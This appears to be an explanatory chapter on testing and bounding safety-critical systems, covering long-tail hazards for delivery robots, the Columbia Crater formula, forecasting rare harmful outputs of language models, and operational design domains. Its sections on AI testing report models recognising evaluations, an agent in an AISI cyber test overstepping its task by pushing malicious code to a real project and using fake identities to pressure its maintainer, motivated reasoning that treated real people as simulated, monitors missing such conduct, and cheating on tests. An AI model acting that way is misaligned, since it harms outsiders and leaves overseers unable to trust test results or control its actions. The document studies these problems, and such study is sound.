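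Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues that rare events set a limit on what a company can achieve by driving, finding problems and fixing them. The limit depends on how many kinds of rare event there are. Compare two imaginary cities in which the robot meets a new hazard equally often:

| | Few kinds of hazard | Many kinds of hazard |
|---|---|---|
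| Number of kinds | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | 1 in 10,000 trips | 1 in 100 million trips |
| Frequency of all kinds together | 1 in 1,000 trips | 1 in 1,000 trips |
| Hazards met in 50,000 trips | about 50 | about 50 |
| Different kinds among them | probably all 10 | about 50 |
| Reduction in hazards after fixing every kind seen | nearly 100% | about 0.05% |

In the first city the engineers finish the job in 50,000 trips. In the second they work just as hard, but after a million trips they will have reduced the hazards by only about 1%. The second city has a heavy tail, meaning that each event is very unlikely but there are so many of them that together they matter. Engineers can use the Good-Turing estimate to tell the two cities apart, because hardly any kind of event will appear only once in the first city's log, while nearly every kind will in the second's.

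In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman expects public roads to resemble the second city. He compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A million Powerball tickets will probably not include a grand prize, because the odds are about one in 292 million, but the grand prize exists. Many of the rare events are also unusual combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a stop sign's pole, a car should stop, wait for the person to cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding up the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. Having pedestrians, poles and stop signs in the training data does not ensure that the car can tell these situations apart.

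Attempts to fix a problem may also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

Koopman supports the claim of a heavy tail with examples rather than a measured distribution, so it is uncertain how heavy the tail is. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes also suggests that a fleet can perform well while still encountering surprises. Koopman agrees that a company doesn't have to catch every rare event, only enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks that is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

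### Changes between test and use

Developers test a system before release, usually at a few sites, so the tests miss conditions found only at other sites. Dietterich points out that learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If the system mostly runs in conditions that the training data covered poorly, its error can be arbitrarily large.

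Developers can reweight their test results to correct for a change in the mixture of inputs, but that is not enough if the system also becomes worse at each kind of case. Wong and colleagues (2021), at the University of Michigan, studied a model made by the software company Epic that many American hospitals were using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Using data from 38,455 hospital stays, they measured the model's AUC, which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5. The developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the model achieved 0.63 in Michigan. At the alert level they examined, it missed two thirds of the 2,552 cases. A difference in how common sepsis is would not by itself change the AUC. But the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently from the developer,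 which may explain part of the gap.

Zech and colleagues (2018) found a clearer reason for a loss of this kind. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, and networks could identify an X-ray's hospital almost perfectly. A network could therefore guess the diagnosis well by recognising the hospital, but this did not help with X-rays from Indiana.

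Both systems are old, and their exact losses reveal little about current ones, but the problem with the tests is more general. The shortcut improved the pneumonia network's score at the two original hospitals, so a larger test there would have made the researchers more confident without exposing the fault.

### Assumptions nobody tested

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and struck the front edge of the left wing, making a hole that let in superheated air during re-entry. NASA staff saw the strike on film the next day, and engineers spent part of the flight trying to assess the damage.

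They used a formula called Crater, which estimates how deep a piece of debris will penetrate the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. Engineers had developed the original version in 1966 for tiny meteoroids. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the later version was

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6)),

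where p is the depth, L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, ρ_P is its density, and V is the part of its velocity at right angles to the tile. V* is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The number 0.0195 came from experiments. Anyone can put a diameter of six inches into this formula and get an answer, whether or not an experiment has ever used debris of that size.

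The Board compared the conditions behind the formula with those of the Columbia analysis:

| Parameter | Tested or validated | Columbia analysis | Within limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches | no |
| Size of block | up to 3 × 1 × 1 inches | 20 × 10 × 6 inches | no |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches | no |
| Type of tile | LI-900 | LI-900 and LI-2200 | in part |
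| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 | yes |
| Density of debris | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot | yes |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second | yes |

The piece of debris was within the limits for speed, density and proportions, but it was 400 times larger than anything in the tests. Nobody had tested larger debris because nobody believed it could hit the shuttle.

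Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, but the engineers discounted this result for two reasons. They knew that the formula ignored a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile, which might have been a good reason. Crater had also overestimated the damage in tests with small debris, so they regarded it as a "conservative" tool and assumed that the real damage would be less severe. But those tests used pieces of up to three cubic inches, and gave no grounds for expecting Crater to overestimate the damage from a piece of 1,200 cubic inches. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board writes that outside the validated limits Crater's precision was "unknown".

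The foam that struck Columbia made a hole in the front edge of the wing, not in the tiles. The edge was made of reinforced carbon panels, for which the engineers had a formula similar to the one for the tiles. It was based on tests with small pieces of ice in 1984, when ice was the only realistic threat anyone had considered. The formula predicted that debris would go through a panel if it hit at more than 15 degrees, and one possible path for the foam ended at a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody analyzed the panels further. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers never heard a full account of the assumptions and uncertainties.

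The managers had their own reason to feel safe, because shuttles had lost foam on earlier flights and still come home. After STS-112 lost foam, the argument for continuing to fly was that no shuttle had suffered damage that threatened its safety in 112 flights. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's mission, looked at this argument again during the flight and called it "lousy" in an email. But three days later she asked, "We've seen pieces of this size before haven't we?" at the meeting where her team accepted that the foam strike did not threaten the flight.

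Even if all 112 flights had been fair trials of foam strikes, the 3/n bound would have allowed a loss about once in 37 flights. The flights were much weaker evidence than that, because in most of them no large piece of foam had hit a wing. On STS-112 the foam had hit one of the booster rockets, and the managers did not examine this difference. Engineers asked three times for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, which might have replaced the assumptions with an observation, but they never got them.

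### Whether the unknown part has shrunk

ISO's driving standard, ISO 21448, has a simple grid for thinking about untested conditions. It divides the situations a vehicle may meet by whether anyone knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For the delivery robot it might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A dry pavement by day | Snow, which the engineers left out of the design |
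| **Unknown** | A street fair that nobody planned for, and that the robot gets through without trouble | A glass bus shelter, before the first crash |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They deal with known hazards by improving the design or restricting use. They first have to find the unknown ones, for example by driving in varied places, searching in simulation and studying accidents.

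Counting the hazards that have moved from the bottom row to the top doesn't show how many are left. The company in the second imaginary city could announce 1,000 newly discovered hazards and still have 99,000 to find. A falling rate of discovery is better evidence. If the Good-Turing estimate for the robot's log drops from 5% to 1%, new kinds of event have become rarer where the robot has been working. The remaining 1% could still include the most dangerous events, and the estimate covers only events that the robot can notice. The old log may also be a poor guide to another city, or even to the same city after someone puts up a new kind of bus shelter. So a company can have evidence that surprises have become less frequent in stated conditions, but it cannot know that there are fewer unknown hazards overall.

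A log of new kinds of situations would not have helped Columbia, because NASA already knew about foam strikes. Its managers had in effect put them in the top left box, for known situations that are not hazardous, although no test justified this for a piece of foam the size of a suitcase. To find mistakes like this, someone has to go through that box and check which test justifies each entry.

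## Testing general-purpose AI models before wide release

The delivery robot has one job, so its engineers can at least start a list of the conditions that matter. People use a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, for many different jobs. One customer uses it to draft a letter of complaint, another to explain a blood test and another to repair a database. Each use needs its own standard of acceptable performance, and the developer doesn't know in advance which uses people will find, so it is hard even to write down a validated envelope for the model.

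A request in ordinary language has no fixed list of factors for testers to vary, unlike weather, where they can divide rain into five levels. Many models also work as agents, carrying out long tasks by running programs, browsing websites and sending messages. An agent works with other people's websites and software, which change without notice, and each of its actions affects what it encounters next.

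Test sets also contain far fewer queries than models process in use, usually hundreds or thousands compared with billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). If a model answers 1,000 test queries without a failure, the 3/n bound puts its failure rate below 0.3%, which still allows up to three million failures a day at a billion queries a day.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

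Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, looked for a way to learn more from a test that finds no failures. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Testers usually take one output per query and record a pass or a fail. They would almost certainly record a pass whether the query gets a harmful answer one time in 10,000 or one time in ten billion, although the first should worry them much more.

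The method therefore starts by estimating each test query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a single output shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can sample many outputs and count how many show it, or they can calculate the model's probability of producing one particular harmful text, which takes much less computation.

Next, they convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p),

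using natural logarithms. The score rises with p. A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, one in 10,000 becomes −2.22, and one half becomes 0.37. The reason for this odd-looking formula is a result in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow a pattern called a Gumbel distribution. If the scores do so, the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ, falls in nearly a straight line as ψ increases.

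The testers then fit that line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

to the ten highest scores in the test, ignoring the rest. In a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth highest score marks the top 1% and the highest marks the top 0.1%.

Finally, they extend the line. In n queries, the riskiest one should have a score that about one query in n exceeds, so they set S equal to 1/n and get

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

Reversing the first formula turns this score back into a probability.

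Suppose the line runs through a probability of one in a million for the tenth highest query and one in 10,000 for the highest. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies log p by two thirds, which gives these forecasts:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
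| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

If the testers had taken one output per query, their 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no harmful answer. According to the forecast, a million queries will probably include one that has about a 1 in 15 chance of getting a harmful answer each time it is run.

The same line yields two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as one half. The other is the aggregate risk, or the chance of at least one harmful output when each of n queries gets one answer:

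1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The total risk across many queries can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of a million queries independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the probability of at least one harmful output is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking how to make it. They made forecasts from a small part of each set and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% were that close.

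They compared this with a simpler method, the log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The baseline underestimated the riskiest query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. An unbiased method would do so half the time, so the new method leans towards overestimating, which is the safer mistake when deciding whether to release a model. In estimating the share of queries above a threshold, the new method was wrong by a factor of about six or seven on average, and the baseline by a factor of thousands.

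Most of these experiments used the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword as a stand-in for the chance of any harmful answer. A smaller experiment, with 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampled whole answers and searched them for a telling keyword. Its forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the riskiest query would have an elicitation probability above one half.

Jones and colleagues also tried the method on ordinary use. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those businesses give a model, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and used multiple-choice questions to measure how likely the model was to choose options that increased its own power or kept it running. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may be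 a poor guide to what it would do in a real task.

A factor of ten is a coarse margin, but it is far more than a test of 900 queries with no failures offers by itself, since the 3/n bound only puts the failure rate below one in 300.

The forecasts depend on test queries and later queries coming from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because one generator produced both. In actual use, people who want harmful answers change their queries when the first ones fail, and customers find new uses as models improve. The method corrects for the number of queries but not for a change in their kind, so it has the same weakness as the robot's October trips. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and leave distribution shift for later work.

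Another worry is how far the forecasts extrapolate. The researchers checked them for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as in the test, because generating more was too expensive. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. The researchers expect the line to extend that far, but nobody has checked, and a line fitted to ten points can shift a good deal when one of them changes.

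### Harmful answers after thousands of attempts

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much testers miss by taking only one output per query. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they took each model's most predictable answer and then sampled 10,000 answers from that model. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

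| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one output | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On the usual test, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe and Phi-4 only slightly safer, but after 10,000 samples Phi-4 is clearly safer than both.

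The right-hand column depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would put about 63% of the requests in that column. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. The differences between the models suggest that judging errors don't account for most of the result, since the same judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B.

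Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes too much computation for routine use, so researchers developed a shortcut. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and then weight each answer to reflect how likely the original model was to produce it. The weighted results matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, while 500 ordinary samples would most likely contain no harmful answer. The shortcut requires access to the model's internals, which developers have but most outside testers don't.

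The faster method let them study the effect of wording. They had a model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or adding tricks. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A tester who estimated the risk for only the original wording, however precisely, would know little about the risk when users phrase the same request differently.

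Angell and colleagues recommend estimating the risk over many wordings. Using 30% of the 7,725 rewritten requests, they predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. The task was fairly easy because a random split puts different wordings of the same question in both parts. They also tested only single questions, on models that answer without intermediate reasoning, whereas many current models reason at length and act over hundreds of steps.

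### Models that recognise a test

Both methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. But the text of a task may contain clues that it is a test, and a model may change its behavior in response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will perform in practice, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

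According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview showed signs that the model had considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test. These signs were most common in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown.

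Good test results are hard to interpret when a model may have recognised that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, chances to sabotage safety research. Neither attempted it unprompted. But AISI said it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation.

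### The AISI incident of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI set seven models a cyber security challenge to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the filters developers normally use to block dangerous behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

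In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine out of 43 runs. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

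The design of the test contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the necessary instructions. AISI did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models with safety training did not need that instruction. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake with the Crater formula when they relied on experience with much smaller debris.

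The public cannot use Mythos 5 in this configuration, so nine runs out of 43 is not an estimate of how often it would behave this way in ordinary use. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other conditions.

### What the replays found

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI then replayed the most serious run in simulation. In that run, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, and the researchers wanted to know whether better information would have stopped it.

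An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

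With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. Only an explicit section telling it not to attack made a large difference, and it still continued in three of 25 replays.

Testers can't rely on asking a model what it ought to do, because its answer may not match its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models and found this gap in all but Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, which never attacked. The size of the gap depends on the question. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would come to harm, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

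Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments that models gave for treating the maintainer as simulated, and identified 15 kinds that were clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but such files are common in projects by human programmers. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 produced more of them than any other model. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks, but they had too little information about the training to confirm it.

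They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, several times each, to find out whether the incident was a fluke. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column shows the main reason the model gave in its written reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
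|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

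GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack where attacking is easier. The 3/n bound would put the attack rate for Opus 5.5 below 1% in scenarios like these, but that bound is too low because it assumes independent runs, and the 300 runs repeat 100 scenarios three times.

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but this may not be due to their training, because they were also much more likely to recognise the test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would respect its limits, in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The newer models raised the suspicion far more often, both unprompted and when asked. In the replays of the original incident, Opus 5.5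 generally did not attack after raising it.

Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A well-behaved model and one that behaves well only in tests would both get 0%, so testers cannot tell them apart from the scores alone. They would need scenarios that the newer models cannot distinguish from real work.

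A test can also overstate bad conduct if the model recognizes that the situation is simulated. GPT-6 Astra's output correctly identified its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. If it would have been more careful with real people, its 32% result is too high. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take bad conduct in a simulation seriously. Models may also mistake real situations for simulations. Mythos 5's output had described real people as simulated, and OpenAI has reported that 0.76% of its real internal traffic contained signs of a model treating its situation as a simulation.

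### Scores that depend on the testers

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes testing what a model can do from testing whether it will misbehave. In a test of ability, a low score may mean only that the testers failed to draw the ability out. The number of attempts matters, as Angell and colleagues showed, and so do the tools and time the testers allow. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 4.8 wrote such long reasoning that 153 of its 200 runs reached the text length limit before the planned end. Järviniemi and colleagues think its rate of 8% might have been higher in longer runs.

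Cheating can also distort a score, because a model that finds the answer by a forbidden method has not shown that it can solve the problem. In another analysis, AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tests.

Trying hard to draw out a model's abilities makes a test less like ordinary use. AISI had good reason to remove the filters and open the internet connection, since a determined attacker might do the same. But a test in those conditions cannot measure how often the model fails for customers who use it with the filters on. Developers need separate tests for what a model can be made to do and how often it fails in ordinary use, and should state the configuration alongside each result.

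### Tests from real usage, staged release and monitoring

AI developers have some advantages over robot makers. They can keep records of what people ask, so they don't have to guess the operational profile from scratch. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small beta test, and hope that for many kinds of risk the old queries will resemble the new ones. OpenAI has begun to forecast misbehaviour by simulating internal traffic from Codex, its coding tool. Tests based on real usage should also be harder for a model to recognise, because the tasks came from people doing real work. They are weakest for a new model with new abilities, because the old records contain no examples of uses that were previously impossible.

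Staged release deals with part of this problem. A developer gives the model to a few users, examines the results, and then gives it to more. Jones and colleagues have checked their forecasting method over a factor of 100, so a developer might go from 1,000 test queries to 100,000 in a beta test, ten million in a limited release and a billion in general use. Each stage supplies new data for the next forecast. Jones and colleagues also point out that forecasts made during use suffer less from distribution shift.

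Staged release works as a test only if the early users resemble the later ones. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 was available by invitation only, while the public got Fable 5, which has safety filters. Restricting access limits the harm that Mythos 5 can do, but the conduct of invited organisations is weak evidence of what uninvited users would ask of it. Staged release is also a poor way to discover a failure so serious that it must not happen even once.

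Outside testers do not always see a model before its release. The journalist Paul Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic bypassed the institute for the first time, so the institute could add the model to its comparison only after release.

Monitoring after release can catch failures that earlier tests missed. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that developers should rely mainly on staged release and live monitoring rather than pre-release tests. Developers can search for failures on a very large scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned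 about 481 million transcripts, largely from tests, training and internal work. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That result is reassuring about the transcripts in the scan if the filter and the reviewing model didn't miss much. The review stage has a known weakness. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning presented its actions as legitimate. In July, AISI was alerted when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of its systems, after the agent had already acted. AISI is now building monitors that can block an action while a test is running.

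## How the boundaries of safe operation are written down

A monitor can stop an AI agent or a delivery robot at the edge of its permitted conditions only if someone has written those conditions in a form the monitor can check. "Not for use in bad weather" fails this test because the robot has no sensor for bad weather, and two customers may disagree about whether steady drizzle counts. Engineers in automated driving have the most developed method for writing such limits, the operational design domain (ODD), and people in other fields have borrowed it.

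### Writing an ODD

The robot's company could replace the "all weather" label with a new ODD that covers only the conditions it has tested: dry weather by day and night, and light rain by day.

The engineers begin by choosing attributes. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, provides a list for road vehicles, which the British standards body BSI published as the specification PAS 1883. It has three branches: scenery (everything that doesn't move), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements, which include traffic and the vehicle's own speed. The human driver is not part of the ODD, although Khastgir expects drivers to take its limits into account. Ship designers have proposed a wider "operational envelope" that includes the crew's abilities, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver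 Capability* (2026). The robot's company should probably include the staff who load the robot and how long it has been out, because its camera gets dirty over time.

Each attribute then needs a range. Under PAS 1883, makers give rainfall in millimetres per hour and state the period and area over which they averaged it. The suggested bands are light rain below 2.5 mm an hour, moderate rain up to 7.6 and heavy rain up to 50. The company tested in up to 3 mm an hour and called it "light rain", but 3 mm an hour is moderate on this scale.

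Next, the engineers rule out combinations of conditions that are acceptable separately. Khastgir gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only at 40 mph in rain. For the robot, the important combination is rain at night, which nobody has tested. Finally, the engineers decide how the robot or its operators will observe each attribute during a trip. The result might look like this:

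| Attribute | Permitted range | How the company checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped pavements in one district, slope up to 8% | Satellite positioning and the map |
| Rain | Up to 3 mm an hour, averaged over one minute | Rain gauge on the robot |
| Snow and ice | None falling or lying | Camera, thermometer and weather service |
| Visibility | At least 100 metres | Sensor at the depot |
| Pedestrians | Up to ten within five metres | Camera |
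| Speed | Up to 6 km/h | Wheel sensor |
| Users | Shop staff who have taken the loading course | Staff login |
| Duration | Up to four hours since someone cleaned the camera | Clock |
| Forbidden combinations | Rain with light below 2,000 lux; rain with speed above 4 km/h | Rain gauge, light sensor and wheel sensor |

The figures are invented, except for 2,000 lux, which is the lower limit of daytime in PAS 1883. The rain gauge is on the robot because rainfall can vary over tens of metres. The visibility sensor is at the depot, so it will not detect a patch of fog by the river.

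Visibility has an exact definition. It is the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. In even fog, the share of light that gets through a distance d is therefore

0.05^(d/V),

where V is the visibility. If V is 100 metres, 55% of the light from a pedestrian 20 metres away reaches the robot's camera. If V is 50 metres, only 30% does. Engineers can produce both kinds of fog in a test chamber and find out when the camera stops detecting people, which they could never do for "bad weather".

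Visibility refers to light that people can see, so it may be a poor guide to how well a radar will work. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) compares it with physical measures such as droplet size and intensity. The physical measures relate more directly to the effect on sensors, but visibility is easier to understand and more likely to appear in old weather records.

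### What the driving standards provide

The usual definition of an ODD comes from SAE J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It mentions broad kinds of restriction, such as geography and time of day, but doesn't list them in detail. PAS 1883 provided a detailed list but no fixed format. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), made the list international and added format requirements. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) then turned PAS 1883 into a guide to the ISO standard. Under ISO 34503, a vehicle at Level 5, the highest level of automation, needs no ODD because by definition it has no limits on its operating conditions.

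A maker can use these standards to describe what it knows about its vehicle in a form that a regulator or a city council can compare with other descriptions. The standards can't determine where the maker should set a limit, but they do make vague entries risky. Under PAS 1883, a maker that lists a broad attribute has to comply with everything listed under it, so "Rainfall: yes" would include a cloudburst of more than 100 mm an hour.

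PAS 1883 includes a real example from a trial of automated vehicles at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The vehicles could operate in wind of up to 15 metres per second and rain of up to 10 mm an hour. The example gives the operational design domain both as a checklist and as text, because a checklist with one row per attribute cannot easily express combinations of attributes. The checklist allows the vehicles to drive through snow and standing water in "small depths only", while the text allows both without mentioning depth. Even the checklist's "small" is too vague, like "bad weather", because nobody can tell whether a puddle of four centimetres is within the limit.

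An ODD also does not specify what the vehicle should do in the permitted conditions. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) therefore combines ODD conditions with a list of 21 driving behaviours to produce scenarios for testing.

### Letting a computer check the definition

Software can catch some careless entries. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) translated the ISO 34503 list into Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files. The maker fills in a template that gives each attribute a type and a permitted range. Some values have defaults, but the maker has to choose others, such as whether traffic drives on the left or the right. The program then produces either a file that test software can read or an error message.

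To demonstrate this, Skoglund and colleagues entered a speed limit of 31 (the printed code gives no unit) in a template with a maximum of 30, and the program rejected it. They call the method a proof of concept and judge that it fully met five of their eight criteria and partly met the other three. It lacks built-in version management, for example, so makers need another tool to record who changed a limit and why. The check only compares an ODD with its template, so it gives no evidence that the vehicle can drive safely at 30.

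Their template is restrictive, meaning that only listed conditions are inside the ODD. A permissive ODD includes everything that nobody has excluded. The choice matters for conditions the engineers overlook. Glass bus shelters, for example, are inside a permissive ODD until someone excludes them, but outside a restrictive one unless a broad entry such as "street furniture" covers them.

### Deriving the conditions from data

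Experts can usually give a range for each attribute, but find it harder to say how the attributes limit one another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the operational design domain (ODD) from records of past operation.

Their program starts with conditions that someone has labelled as inside the ODD. It gives each one a bell-shaped curve, called an affinity, which equals 1 at the recorded condition and falls towards 0 further away. For a new condition x, the program combines the affinities:

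α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

If condition x has an affinity of 0.6 to one record and 0.5 to another, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition is inside the ODD if the total reaches a threshold. The program sets this threshold using held-back records, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of them, such as 10%. If the total for a condition labelled as outside the ODD is too high, the program narrows the curves responsible until the total is low enough.

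Christensen and colleagues tested this method on two versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose real limits they knew, using 622,110 recorded states for one and 385,925 for the other. Over 99% of the sampled conditions that the program placed inside the ODD belonged there. But it left out about 41% of the conditions that belonged in the first ODD and 54% in the second, because the records did not reach large parts of either. Wrongly excluding conditions is safer than wrongly admitting them, but it would keep an operator from using the system in many conditions that should be permitted. In a test with a forbidden region in the middle of the data, the tightest convex boundary around all the records wrongly admitted 55% of the points in that region, compared with 4% for the new method and 0.6% once it had examples of forbidden points.

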